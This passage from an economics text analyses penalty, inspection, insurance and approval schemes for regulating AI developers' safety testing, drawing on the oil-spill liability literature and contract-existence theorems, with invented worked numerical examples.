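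Legal limits on liability can be very low. Before 1970, American law limited a ship owner's liability to the value of whatever was left of the ship. The supertanker Torrey Canyon did over 16 million dollars of damage off the coasts of Britain and France in 1967, and an American court limited its owners' liability to 50 dollars, the value of the one surviving lifeboat, though they eventually paid about 3 million under an international agreement. In 1970, Congress set the limit for cleanup costs at 100 dollars per ton of the vessel, up to 14 million dollars. Four years later, the owner of a barge that had spilled oil into the Mississippi stopped cleaning up when his costs reached the limit, and the Coast Guard had to finish the job at a cost of about 1 million dollars.

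Gawande and Bohara explain that the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 puts a ceiling on liability for large spills so that the threat of a ruinous penalty does not drive ships out of the oil trade. The ceiling relaxes the participation constraint but weakens the incentive to prevent spills.

### Cohen's two spills

Cohen gives an example in which a ceiling on the penalty makes it impossible to induce the right level of care by penalizing harm alone. A ship owner can spend either 1 or nothing on care. Without care, he has a spill of size 1 with probability 0.4 and of size 2 with probability 0.6. Care reverses these probabilities. The owner loses cargo worth 1 for each unit of oil spilled. A spill of size x does 2x² of damage to other people, which is 2 for the small spill and 8 for the large one. Nobody cleans up the oil, and the authorities trace 30 per cent of spills.

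| Average cost | No care | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0 | 1.0 |
| Lost oil | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Damage to others | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Total cost to society | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Owner's cost without penalties | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Society gains 0.4 if the owner takes care, but the owner loses 0.8. The penalties have to make up that difference. Let F₁ be the penalty for a small spill and F₂ the penalty for a large one. Care makes the large spill less likely by 0.2 and the small spill more likely by 0.2, and the owner pays only when the authorities trace the spill, so care reduces his average penalty by

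0.3 × 0.2 × (F₂ − F₁) = 0.06 · (F₂ − F₁).

This has to be at least 0.8, so F₂ must exceed F₁ by at least 13⅓. Without a ceiling, dividing the damage by the probability of detection gives F₁ = 6⅔ and F₂ = 26⅔, which meet this requirement because they are 20 apart.

If the owner cannot pay more than 10, the gap between the penalties for a small and a large spill can be at most 10, with no penalty for a small spill and the maximum for a large one. Care then saves the owner 0.6 in penalties, which is 0.2 too little to induce it. If the regulator kept the usual penalty for small spills and capped the penalty for large ones at 10, the gap would be only 3⅓ and care would save him 0.2. Under a ceiling, heavy fines for small harms can therefore weaken the incentive to prevent large ones. Cohen notes that the regulator could widen the gap by paying owners who have only a small spill, but he leaves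 subsidies out of his analysis.

His solution is to penalise the lack of care as well. When the authorities trace a spill, they also check whether the owner took care, and add a surcharge S if he did not. The owner takes care if

0.06 · (F₂ − F₁) + 0.3 · S ≥ 0.8.

Cohen's figures are F₁ = 6, F₂ = 7 and S = 3, so the owner never owes more than 10. His average cost is 4.48 without care and 4.32 with it, so he takes care. Adding one unit to the surcharge S encourages care as much as adding five units to the gap between F₁ and F₂, because careful owners have large spills 40 per cent of the time but never pay the surcharge. A surcharge of 2⅔ would be enough to make him take care, even with no other penalty.

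The surcharge adds a negligence rule to strict liability. Negligence rules work with smaller penalties, about 147 million dollars instead of 400 million in the AI firm's case. A firm that can pay an amount between those figures will therefore test properly under negligence but not under strict liability. If it can pay only 100 million, neither rule is enough without inspections.

### Inspections for the harm above the ceiling

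Cohen's regulator checks the owner's care after a spill. Gawande and Bohara's regulator inspects ships beforehand, and uses fines for safety violations to deter the spills that the harm penalty cannot. Let L be the legal ceiling on the harm penalty and x_L the size of spill at which the ordinary penalty reaches it. As before, H(x) is the damage, G(x) the cleanup cost and d(x) the probability of detection. The harm penalty is

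F(x) = [H(x) + G(x)] / d(x) for spills up to x_L,
F(x) = L for larger spills.

The fine for a ship with v violations is

A(v) = (1 / q(v)) · ∫ [H(x) + G(x) − L] · f(x | v) dx, taken over spills larger than x_L.

Here q(v) is the probability that an inspection finds the violations, and f(x | v) is the probability density of a spill of size x from a ship with v violations. The term in brackets is the part of the cost that the harm penalty leaves unpaid. The formula averages this unpaid amount over the large spills such a ship might have, then divides by q(v).

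To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ship with ten violations has one chance in 1,000 of a spill costing 150 million dollars. If the ceiling is 50 million, the unpaid part is 100 million, which averages 100,000 dollars once the chance of a spill is counted. If inspectors find the violations half the time, the fine is 200,000 dollars. Gawande and Bohara point out that these fines need not burden most owners. The fines are meant to prevent only very large spills, so the regulator can charge nothing until violations pass a high threshold.

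When the harm penalty is capped at 100 million dollars, the AI firm needs only a modest fine to make it evaluate adequately. Its expected cost, including the harm penalty, is 3.8 million dollars if it spends 1.8 million on evaluation and 5.1 million if it spends the required 4.6 million, so stopping short saves it about 1.3 million. If inspectors visit with a probability of 10 per cent and make no mistakes, a fine of about 13 million dollars for inadequate evaluation is enough to make the firm spend the required amount. The minimum fine was 46 million without any harm penalty, so the capped penalty still provides much of the incentive to evaluate.

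Gawande and Bohara's fine is larger because it is based on harm. Investigators trace half of the AI firm's harms, and the firm's payment is capped at 100 million dollars, so it pays 50 million on average for a harm that costs 200 million, leaving 150 million unpaid. Under a fine of 150 · [p(e) − p(e*)] / q, the firm would owe 135 million dollars if it did no evaluation and 45 million if it spent 1.8 million, and it would choose to spend 4.6 million. Gawande and Bohara's own formula subtracts the whole cap, which assumes that the authorities trace every large spill, as they nearly do with oil. Applied to the AI firm, it would subtract 100 million instead of 50 million, and the firm would spend 4.0 million and leave a 1.3 per cent chance of harm.

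The Oil Pollution Act also lifts its cap on liability if the owner was negligent or wilfully broke safety rules. After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon paid about 1 billion dollars in a settlement with the state and federal governments and another 2 billion for cleanup. Gawande and Bohara attribute the size of these payments to the finding that Exxon had not provided a rested crew. If the AI firm lost its cap whenever it had spent less than 4.6 million dollars, it would comply without inspections, provided that it owned at least 189 million dollars and investigators could establish afterwards what it had spent.

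### Violations and spills in the Coast Guard's records

Fining violations makes sense only if violations predict harm. Gawande and Bohara tested this on Coast Guard records of American tank ships and barges from 1990 to 1998. These vessels accounted for 35 per cent of the oil pollution in American waters. Using 1,711 annual observations of individual ships and about 37,000 of individual barges, they estimated how the number of spills and the amount of oil spilled varied with the violations inspectors had found and the hours they had spent inspecting. The estimates controlled for the vessel's age, its design and any legal cases against it.

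Violations predicted spills for both kinds of vessel. For tank ships, doubling the number of violations was associated with about 27 per cent more oil spilled and about 80 per cent more spills. (Gawande and Bohara report 34 and 85 per cent because they read their coefficients directly as percentages.) For barges, the amount of oil rose by a similar proportion and the number of spills more than doubled.

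The size of these estimates depends on a statistical correction. Inspectors find more violations when they inspect for longer, and they may inspect for less time when spills become rarer. Gawande and Bohara therefore used only the variation in violations that they could predict from the inspection budget, the region, the type of inspection and the vessel's characteristics. Without this correction, the estimates for tank ships fall to about 15 per cent more oil and 25 per cent more spills.

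Inspection hours had no reliable relationship with spills. Perhaps more inspections prevented few spills because the Coast Guard did not fine the violations they uncovered. Gawande and Bohara also say the Coast Guard may already have been spending its hours where they did the most good, which could hide the effect of inspections.

The records provide no test of the combined contract, because nobody paid a fine for a violation. Violations may predict spills because careless owners have more of both. In that case, fines would help if they made owners more careful, but not if owners only learned to pass inspections. The estimates also cover spills of every size, while the contract uses fines to deter only those above the ceiling. Spills of any size were uncommon, and the share of tank ships and barges that had one in a year fell from about 10 per cent in 1990 to less than 5 per cent in 1998.

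Gawande and Bohara recommend starting with lighter fines than their formula would allow for owners who repeat violations, and using the full fines only if the lighter ones fail. Many owners want to comply and find inspections useful because they learn what needs repair. Gawande and Bohara cite a survey of homebuilders in which helpful inspectors encouraged a sense of obligation to comply. An AI regulator would have a further reason for caution because it lacks ten years of records linking missed tests to later harm.

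### When the ceiling is what the firm owns

If the law caps penalties for harm, the regulator can still charge a separate fine for violations. But if the cap is set by the firm's assets, the fine counts toward it too, because the firm pays every penalty from the same assets. Cohen's example therefore requires the spill penalty and the surcharge to total less than 10. Gawande and Bohara apply their cap only to the harm penalty.

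The difference hardly matters to an AI firm with 100 million dollars. If it pays a fine of 13 million, it still has 87 million to lose if its system then causes harm, and the minimum fine rises only slightly. The difference matters much more to poorer firms. The table below assumes that the regulator can take everything the firm owns, either after harm is traced to the firm or after an inspection finds its evaluation inadequate.

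| What the regulator can collect (million dollars) | Effort with the harm penalty alone (million dollars) | Probability of harm | Lowest chance of inspection that secures 4.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.6 | 1% | none needed |
| 100 | 1.8 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 0 | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 44% |
| 5 | 0 | 10% | 92% |

The regulator must inspect poor firms much more often than rich ones. If it inspects one firm in ten, no fine will make a firm comply if that firm has less than about $33 million. Requiring every firm to hold $400 million would solve the problem, but it would keep most small firms out of the market.

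Inspections also do not ensure that a poor firm repairs the flaws it finds. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a repair costs the firm 20 million dollars in lost sales. Investigators trace half of all harms, so releasing the flawed system costs the firm half its assets on average. If the firm has less than 40 million dollars, it will run the required tests, pass the inspection and release the flawed system anyway.

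A legal ceiling on penalties is the same for every firm it covers, but a firm can limit how much it is able to pay by owning few assets. Pommey cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, which found that large companies tended to buy hazardous inputs from small firms with few assets. Other large companies set up special subsidiaries to do the risky work. An AI company could similarly release its most dangerous system through a subsidiary that owns little else, and the regulator would then have to decide which company to fine.

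### Which party to fine

Earlier economists had concluded that only the total fine affects how much care a company and its contractor take, not how the regulator divides the fine between them. If the regulator fines the contractor, he charges more for the job, and the company ends up bearing the cost. This result, known as the Equivalence Principle, assumes that the company always leaves the contractor with enough money to pay the fine.

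Pommey drops that assumption. In the model, a company hires an agent to prevent an accident and cannot see how hard the agent works. Nobody knows how much money the agent will have when an accident happens. The regulator sets a total fine F and charges a share α of it to the agent. Together, the company and the agent expect to pay

Ω = E[min(α · F, l)] + (1 − α) · F,

where l is the agent's wealth. Whenever the agent might run out of money, Ω is less than F. Pommey proves that the effort to prevent accidents never rises, and generally falls, as the agent's share of the fine grows. A regulator that wants as few accidents as possible should therefore fine only the company.

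Suppose the AI firm hires a testing company with assets of 20 million dollars, and the regulator charges each of them half of the 400-million-dollar penalty. Together they expect to pay 220 million dollars for a traced harm instead of 400 million. If we ignore the difficulty of supervising the testing company, they will spend 3.4 million dollars on evaluation, and the chance of harm will be 1.8 per cent.

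Pommey qualifies the result in several ways. If the full fine would drive the company out of business, the regulator has to reduce what the company and its agent together expect to pay, either by lowering the fine or by moving some of it to the agent. If the agent has most of the bargaining power, as a sought-after testing company might, fining only the company can produce too much care. When two partners share the work of prevention and either might be unable to pay, the regulator should divide the fine almost equally, fining the richer one somewhat more. Otherwise the partners will move their money to whichever of them faces the smaller fine.

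The regulator in Pommey's model aims only to reduce accidents, whatever prevention costs, and cannot fine more than the harm, so it cannot raise the fine to make up for harms it fails to trace. The central point does not depend on either assumption, because an agent is not deterred by the part of a fine it cannot pay. A law that divides liability between AI developers and the companies that use their models has the same weakness if many of those companies are small.

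### Compulsory insurance

A regulator can also require firms to insure themselves against penalties they could not pay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) includes mandatory insurance among the measures that work better than damages paid after harm occurs when liability is limited. How well insurance works depends on what the insurer can observe.

Suppose the AI firm owns 100 million dollars and the law requires it to insure against the whole 400-million-dollar penalty. An insurer that breaks even charges the average payout, which is

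0.5 × 400 · p(e) = 20 · exp(−e/2).

If the insurer examines the firm's evaluations and sets the premium accordingly, the firm's total cost is e + 20 · exp(−e/2). The regulator wants to minimise the same total, so the firm spends 4.6 million dollars on testing and pays a premium of 2 million. If the insurer can't judge the evaluations, the premium doesn't depend on them, and a fully insured firm has no reason to test. The insurer expects this and charges 20 million.

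An insurer in that position would leave part of the risk with the firm, as car insurers do with a deductible. The largest deductible the firm could pay is 100 million dollars. The firm would then spend 1.8 million on testing, the same as without insurance, and pay the insurer 6 million to cover the rest. The insurance therefore doesn't make the system safer, but it ensures that there is money to pay the penalty. The firm also now bears the full average cost of the harm, so it is less likely to release a system that isn't worth the risk.

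Compulsory insurance therefore makes firms test more only if insurers check their testing. Insurers, unlike government inspectors, have a financial stake in checking. It lowers the combined cost of testing, deductible and premium from 9.8 to 6.6 million dollars, so a check saves money if it costs less than 3.2 million.

The firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because bankruptcy already protects it from the largest losses. It expects to pay 3.8 million dollars for testing and penalties without insurance, and at least 6.6 million with it. The regulator therefore has to enforce the requirement, but checking whether a firm has a policy is far easier than checking whether its red team worked hard. If the regulator checks every firm, a fine of 2.8 million dollars is enough.

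Insurers may be unwilling to sell the policies. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 report that major insurers were trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, and they link this to uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. An insurer that overestimates the chance of harm will price some useful systems out of the market. Insurers can also go bankrupt, and most could not pay a penalty of 100 billion dollars, which the largest AI disasters might call for.

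### Beta testing and approval

A regulator can also refuse to let a firm release its system. This threat works even on a firm with no assets, and it can stop a firm from releasing a system after the firm's own tests have found a flaw. Guerreiro and colleagues analyse a policy that combines mandatory testing with regulatory approval and does not rely on liability.

Their model has one developer and two periods. The harm to outsiders grows with the number of users, and at the start nobody knows how harmful the system is. The developer can beta test the system by releasing it to a limited number of users in the first period. A test with more users is more likely to reveal something about the risk. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

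If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk, a charge equal to the realised harm would lead the developer to make the right decisions about testing and release. An optimistic developer expects to pay less than the regulator expects it to, so it releases too much. Optimism affects the AI firm as a ceiling on its penalty would. If the firm believes harm is half as likely as it really is, it responds to the 400-million-dollar penalty as though it were 200 million and spends 3.2 million on testing. If it believes harm is a tenth as likely, it does no testing, however much money it has.

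The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the right charge also depends on the developer's beliefs, because the developer bears some of the harm and decides how much testing is worthwhile. The charge should be higher for more optimistic developers, so a developer asked about its beliefs would pretend to be pessimistic.

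Under the policy they favour, the regulator allows full release at once if it considers the risk low. Otherwise it limits the number of users in the first period, then uses the test results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this policy achieves the first-best outcome whatever the developer believes.

The policy also works under limited liability, which Guerreiro and colleagues model by capping the charge in each period at the developer's revenue in that period. Under this cap, charges for realised harm fail in both periods, and charges for expected harm work only in the second. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that some firms already follow a version of the policy voluntarily, and cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing.

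The result depends on the regulator's beliefs being right, because Guerreiro and colleagues use them to measure welfare. A regulator that is too pessimistic would hold back useful systems and still score well in the model. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the developer can withdraw the system after the first period. If it can't, the best policy is either to allow the release or to forbid it. That would apply to a system published for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies.

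The developer in the model also obeys the limits it is given. Guerreiro and colleagues observe that a charge could replace the limits if it confiscated the developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from them. This act-based penalty requires a regulator that can find out how many people use the system. It would also have little effect on a firm that has not yet earned revenue, so the regulator would need the power to block the release.

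## When an optimal enforcement contract exists

Gupta asks whether an optimal enforcement contract exists for AI evaluation. "Exists" could mean any of three things here:

- Some penalty schedule makes the firm choose the effort the regulator wants.
- Some schedule reaches the first-best, so the regulator loses nothing by being unable to see effort.
- One schedule is at least as good as every other the regulator could announce.

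Gupta's definition matches the first of these. The three do not always hold together. When Cohen's ship owner can pay no more than 10, no penalty on spills alone makes him take care. The regulator still has a best schedule, because every penalty it can collect leaves him careless and so they all tie. A regulator can also have many schedules that produce the right effort but no best one, because it can improve on each. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, warn that some simple examples have no optimal solution, then assume for most of their survey that one exists.

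### A fine that can always be larger

The AI firm becomes such an example once inspections cost money. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator 1 million dollars, inspectors make no mistakes, and there is no penalty for harm. The firm does the required 4.6 million dollars of testing if q · A is at least 4.6 million, so the regulator can choose any fine A and inspect with probability q = 4.6 / A. In millions of dollars, the total cost of a release is then

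4.6 (testing) + 2.0 (remaining expected harm) + 4.6 / A (inspection).

| Fine (million dollars) | Chance of inspection | Firm's testing (million dollars) | Cost above the first-best (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 10% | 4.6 | 100,000 |
| 460 | 1% | 4.6 | 10,000 |
| 4,600 | 0.1% | 4.6 | 1,000 |
| 46,000 | 0.01% | 4.6 | 100 |
| any | 0% | 0 | 13.4 million |

Whatever fine the regulator picks, it could save money by doubling the fine and inspecting half as often. The cost can get as close as one likes to the first-best of 6.6 million dollars, but it would equal 6.6 million only if the regulator never inspected, and then the firm would not test at all. So every contract in the first four rows produces the right effort, but none is optimal. Ahmadzadeh (2024), in *Costly state verification with Limited Commitment*, traces the case for high punishments and rare monitoring to Becker's 1968 article,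 and points out that this argument assumes the authorities can enforce very high punishments.

An optimal contract exists if fines have a ceiling. If the firm cannot pay more than 46 million dollars, the regulator must inspect at least 10 per cent of the time to keep the firm compliant, so the best contract is approximately a fine of 46 million dollars with inspections 10 per cent of the time. The regulator could save about 500 dollars more by requiring about 43,000 dollars less testing and inspecting slightly less often. At exactly 10 per cent, the firm is indifferent to whether it tests, and the models assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. If the firm skipped testing instead, the regulator would have to inspect more than 10 per cent of the time. No contract would then be optimal, because there is no smallest rate above 10 per cent, but the regulator could keep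 its loss to pennies by choosing a rate close enough to 10.

Limits other than a ceiling on the fine can also make an optimal contract possible. For example, if the firm's managers treat any chance of inspection below 1 per cent as zero, the best contract is a fine of 460 million dollars with a 1 per cent chance of inspection.

The same difficulty arises with Cohen's harm penalty. If tracing always costs something, the regulator can keep cutting its tracing budget and raising the penalty to compensate, and there is no smallest budget above zero. Cohen's suggestion that minimal spending on detection would be enough therefore doesn't identify an optimal budget.

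The lack of a best contract makes little financial difference, since a regulator that stops at a fine of 460 million dollars does at most 10,000 dollars worse than it could with any other contract. It matters more for the theory. Economists usually look for the best contract by assuming one exists and working out its properties. Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2012), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms*, object that this reasoning has no basis without a proof of existence. The lack of a best contract also suggests a flaw in the model, since a model that always recommends a larger fine has probably left out the drawbacks of large fines.

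### Mirrlees and the risk-averse founder

Risk aversion may not be enough to ensure that an optimal contract exists, as James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s. Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, gives conditions under which contracts based on observable outcomes can come arbitrarily close to the first-best. As Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2011) describe his example in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, the principal punishes only extremely poor results, but does so extremely harshly. The principal always gains by making the punishment harsher and the results that trigger it rarer, but no contract reaches the first-best.

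In a hypothetical example, an AI firm's founders own 100 million dollars and have logarithmic utility, so losing a given percentage of their wealth hurts them equally however rich they are. They spend either 4.6 million dollars on testing or nothing. An inspector scores every release. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 if the firm tested or 0 if it did not. If the score falls below a threshold, the regulator takes a share φ of the founders' wealth.

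On the logarithmic scale, testing costs the founders −ln(0.954) ≈ 0.047 and the fine costs them −ln(1 − φ). Let p₀ be the chance of failing without testing and p₁ the chance of failing with it. The founders test if

(p₀ − p₁) · [−ln(1 − φ)] ≥ 0.047.

| Threshold score | Untested firm fails | Tested firm fails | Share of wealth taken | What founders who test would pay to avoid the risk (dollars) |
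|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 9% | 214,000 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.13% | 26% | 39,000 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 87% | 6,300 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.00003% | all but a fraction of a cent | 950 |

The fine becomes ruinous, but founders who have tested worry about it less and less because they are so unlikely to pay it. This is due to the likelihood ratio, which Hart and Holmstrom describe as a measure of how strongly a result signals that the agent was lazy rather than hard-working. The principal learns nothing from a result with a ratio of one. In the example, a score below 0 is 22 times as likely from an untested system as from a tested one, and a score below −3 is about 4,700 times as likely. Measured in utility, the average burden on founders who test is 0.047 / (ratio − 1), which shrinks towards zero as the ratio grows.

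The argument works only if sufficiently bad results come arbitrarily close to proving low effort and there is no limit to how much a penalty can hurt the founders. Rasmusen calls punishments of this kind "boiling in oil". He notes that boiling embezzlers might be good policy if courts never convicted an innocent person, but that most countries would not allow it. The same reasoning could justify a lighter penalty for murder than for embezzlement if the evidence in murder cases were usually weaker, which conflicts with the common idea that punishment should match the harm.

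If the regulator replaces the score with the pass-or-fail inspection used earlier, which catches 80 per cent of shortfalls and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of compliant firms, the likelihood ratio of a failed inspection is fixed at 8. Each inspection again costs 1 million dollars. The regulator can inspect less often and keep the founders' average loss of utility the same by taking a larger share of their wealth. But the government then collects less money on average, because risk-averse founders lose more utility from a rare, ruinous fine than from smaller, more frequent fines with the same average. The lost revenue is a net loss to society, since the founders are no better off, and it eventually outweighs the saving on inspections.

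| Chance of inspection | Share of wealth taken | Cost above the first-best (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5% | 1.02 |
| 12% | 43% | 0.27 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 0.55 |

Under the best contract, inspectors check about 12 per cent of releases, and a firm that fails pays a fine of about 41 million dollars. The contract needs no ceiling on fines. Risk aversion makes extreme fines costly, but only when inspectors sometimes accuse firms that did their testing.

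### What the existence theorems assume

When no optimal contract exists, there is a sequence of schedules, each better than the last, that does not converge to an actual schedule. Each of the main existence theorems rules this out with a different assumption.

The bluntest way to ensure that an optimal contract exists is to restrict which schedules the regulator may consider. According to Kadan and colleagues, Holmstrom did this in 1979 by setting upper and lower limits on payments and limiting how much a schedule could rise and fall as the result varied. In 1987, Page also limited payments, in a model with more general actions, signals and preferences, and assumed that every sequence of permitted schedules has a subsequence that converges, at each possible result, to a permitted schedule. Kadan and colleagues object that a schedule outside the permitted set might be better. This objection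 seems weaker for a regulator than for an employer, because the law may already limit the regulator's choices. If a law allows only five bands of fines, schedules outside those bands are illegal, and a finite list always has a best option.

Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, put no such restriction on contracts. To prove that an optimal contract exists, they instead assume that there are finitely many possible results and that each has a probability above some positive floor whatever the agent does. No result can then be near-conclusive evidence of laziness, which rules out Mirrlees's example. The error-prone inspection satisfies this assumption, but the bell-curve scores do not. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, whereas a regulator that chooses how often to inspect can itself push the chance of a failed inspection towards zero, as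 it did with the risk-neutral firm. The theorem therefore helps only after something else has fixed the inspection rate.

For a continuous range of results, two papers from the 2000s, by Carlier and Dana and by Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels, prove that an optimal contract exists when the likelihood ratio is capped and certain other conditions hold. One of those conditions is that effort has only one dimension, so the proofs don't cover testing that divides into benchmarks and red-teaming, which has two.

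Moroni and Swinkels (2014), in *Existence and non-existence in the moral hazard problem*, show that an optimal contract can fail to exist even when likelihood ratios are bounded. If the agent's utility falls without limit as he loses a finite amount of wealth, as it does with logarithmic utility, then no optimal contract exists for some costs of effort. If utility falls without limit only as debts grow without limit, an optimal contract exists for every cost of effort, provided the agent stays risk-averse however deep in debt he is. If there is a limit to how badly off the agent can be, an optimal contract always exists.

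Kadan and colleagues use the same idea to prove the most general theorem of the group. They allow many kinds of effort, evidence and reward, and an agent with private information. Their two main economic assumptions are that neither the agent's utility nor the principal's losses can fall below some floor, and that the cost of giving the agent very high utility eventually rises faster than the utility itself. The floor on utility rules out Mirrlees's punishments. A regulator that only fines meets the second assumption automatically, because a firm can do no better than pay nothing.

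They also have to allow lotteries. Suppose the regulator fines a firm if the tenth decimal place of its score is odd, then moves to the hundredth decimal place, then the thousandth. These schedules never settle on an ordinary schedule, but they behave more and more like a coin toss. If the regulator may toss a coin, the series has somewhere to arrive. Kadan and colleagues give conditions under which the best contract needs no lottery. (Rules that judge a firm on test evidence alone have an existence theorem of their own.)

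### When no penalty produces the right effort

These theorems all concern whether a best contract exists, and the best contract may still be bad. As Cohen noted, no harm penalty works if investigators can never trace a harm. In practice, harm penalties stop working well before tracing becomes impossible. If investigators trace 1 per cent of harms, the AI firm's penalty is 20 billion dollars. A firm with 10 billion dollars can pay the full penalty only if investigators trace at least 2 per cent.

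Inspections can solve the regulator's problem here, but only if they reveal the right information. In *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, Chakraborty and McAfee work out exactly what an inspection must reveal for a single penalty schedule to charge every risk-neutral firm, on average, for the harm its conduct causes, whatever the firm privately gains from that conduct.

Suppose a pass-or-fail inspection fails 90 per cent of firms that did no testing, 80 per cent of those that spent 2 million dollars and 10 per cent of those that spent 4.6 million. A firm that always spends 2 million fails 80 per cent of the time, and so does a firm that spends 4.6 million on one release in eight and nothing on the others. The first firm causes 7.4 million dollars of expected harm per release and the second causes 17.75 million. Because the inspection can't distinguish between them, no fine based on it can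 charge both the right amount.

Chakraborty and McAfee prove that this is the only obstacle when there are finitely many actions and results. If the evidence can distinguish any two patterns of conduct that differ in average harm, some schedule works, though it may have to include payments to firms as well as fines. The evidence has to meet this demanding standard because the same schedule must suit every firm. A regulator needs much less evidence to get the effort it wants from one known, risk-neutral firm.

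If the firm can choose any level of effort, the same condition may guarantee only increasingly close approximations to the expected fines the regulator wants. Suppose the regulator wants the expected fine to drop abruptly to zero at 4.6 million dollars. If the evidence changes smoothly with effort, so does the expected fine, and the regulator can make the drop steeper but never vertical. Fines based on noisy evidence of effort may therefore be unable to reproduce even a simple pass mark exactly.

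### Firms that would rather leave

A penalty can also produce the right effort from every firm that stays and still fail, because the firm leaves. Under the harm penalty of 400 million dollars, the AI firm's participation constraint is

R − 4.6 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 400 ≥ 0, so R ≥ 6.6 million dollars.

If the harm penalty is F million dollars, with F above 40, the firm stays in business only if its earnings R are at least 2 + 2 · ln(F/40) million dollars. Doubling the penalty raises this minimum by only about 1.4 million dollars, because the firm tests more and so pays the penalty less often. Raising the penalty to make up for a lower chance of detection doesn't change the minimum, as long as the firm is risk neutral and can pay.

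The public loses from the firm's departure only when the system is worth more than the firm earns from it. Suppose the firm earns 5.5 million dollars and its users gain another 4 million beyond what they pay. Society would gain 2.9 million from a properly tested release, but the firm withdraws. The regulator could cut the harm penalty to 230 million, just low enough to keep the firm. The firm would then spend 3.5 million on testing, and testing and expected harm together would cost about 0.4 million more than at the first-best. Replacing the harm penalty with accurate inspections would keep the firm without lowering the standard.

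The regulator could pay firms instead of fining them. Rasmusen's example of an executive shows how this changes the participation constraint. The executive's pay after a good result must exceed his pay after a bad one by 25. A contract just good enough for him to accept would pay him 55 after a good result and charge him 345 after a bad one. He has no money, so the company instead pays him 25 after a good result and nothing after a bad one. He ends up with 12.5 on average, when 5 would have been enough to hire him.

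An AI regulator in the same position would have to pay large rewards. Suppose a firm has 10 million dollars and faces a 10 per cent chance of inspection and no harm penalty. Even if the regulator can take everything the firm owns when the firm fails an inspection, the regulator must also pay 36 million dollars when the firm passes, or 3.6 million per release on average. Rewards also bring back the original difficulty, since a larger reward lets the regulator inspect less often.

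### A regulator that cannot fine or pay

In Ahmadzadeh's model of pollution control, the regulator can use only standards and inspections. Each firm knows what a cleaner technology would cost it, and the regulator can find out by paying for an audit. Even after the audit, a firm can refuse its standard, for instance by moving to another country.

A simplified version with invented numbers for AI firms shows the regulator's difficulty. Some firms earn $4.6 million from a release, some $3 million and some $1.5 million, and each will leave if testing costs more than it earns. Each system is worth $10 million to its users, and the regulator counts that benefit minus the expected harm. An audit costs $1 million.

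| Firm's earnings (million dollars) | Most testing it will accept (million dollars) | Benefit to users minus harm (million dollars) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 8.0 | Standard of 4.6, no audit |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | Audit, then a standard of 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Let it leave |

Auditing the poorest firms would cost more than their systems are worth, so the regulator forgoes those systems. Ahmadzadeh finds the same three groups when the regulator either always or never audits a given type of firm.

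Rare audits do not work here because there is no fine to raise to make up for auditing less often. If the regulator audited only half the firms that claimed they could afford no more than 3 million dollars, every firm earning 4.6 million would make the same claim, since an audited firm would only face the standard it would have faced anyway.

Ahmadzadeh also shows that if the regulator can promise rewards after an audit, there may be no best policy. The regulator can audit everyone with a tiny probability and give firms that told the truth an enormous reward, such as permission to pollute at a very high rate. The rarer the audit and the larger the reward, the closer the regulator gets to the first-best. Capping rewards rules this out, as does a regulator that cannot commit to giving them. Ahmadzadeh notes that regulators do not use such schemes in practice.

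### How well AI firms fit the conditions

The assumption that the agent has a worst possible outcome almost certainly holds for AI firms, because bankruptcy law, limited liability and statutory caps all limit what owners can lose. The results of Moroni and Swinkels and of Kadan and colleagues therefore imply that a regulator with a fixed inspection rate should have an optimal schedule of fines. If fines are capped, it should have an optimal inspection rate too.

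For a very rich firm, however, that contract looks absurd. If the regulator could take 100 billion dollars, it would inspect only about one release in 22,000 in the running example. A regulator that saw 1,000 releases a year would inspect one about every 22 years, and it's hard to believe that any firm would organise its testing around that. Chakraborty and McAfee observe that courts are typically hostile to punishments out of proportion to the offence, so penalties for the largest AI firms are probably limited by what judges will uphold rather than by what the firms own.

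Inspectors will often misjudge how hard a red team worked, so the likelihood ratio for that evidence stays low and heavy fines based on it would fall on careful firms. But a firm that did its testing would hardly ever forge a test log or have no records at all, so Mirrlees's logic is practical for these violations. The regulator can attach very large fines to them, inspect for them fairly seldom, and impose almost no risk on honest firms.

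Participation is harder to predict. The largest developers earn far more than the 6.6 million dollars in the example, but a firm that serves customers over the internet may be able to leave one country and keep operating elsewhere more easily than a factory could. The participation constraint binds tightly on people who publish models for free. They earn nothing from a release, so unless they value it for other reasons, any expected penalty will deter them, however much the public would have gained.

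## Judging compliance from test results alone

Sometimes a firm has already finished its system when the regulator evaluates it. The firm knows from development how good the system is, while the regulator can only run some tests and look at the answers. This hidden quality creates an adverse selection problem, which calls for a different contract than hidden effort does.

When effort is hidden, any firm could comply, so the regulator looks for a penalty that makes complying the most profitable choice. When quality is hidden, some firms have systems that fall short whatever the penalty, and the regulator wants to keep those firms out of the market while letting the others in. Its main tool is now the participation constraint, which earlier limited how heavily it could penalise firms. The regulator wants this constraint to hold only for firms with good systems.

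### A company that knows its drug is useless

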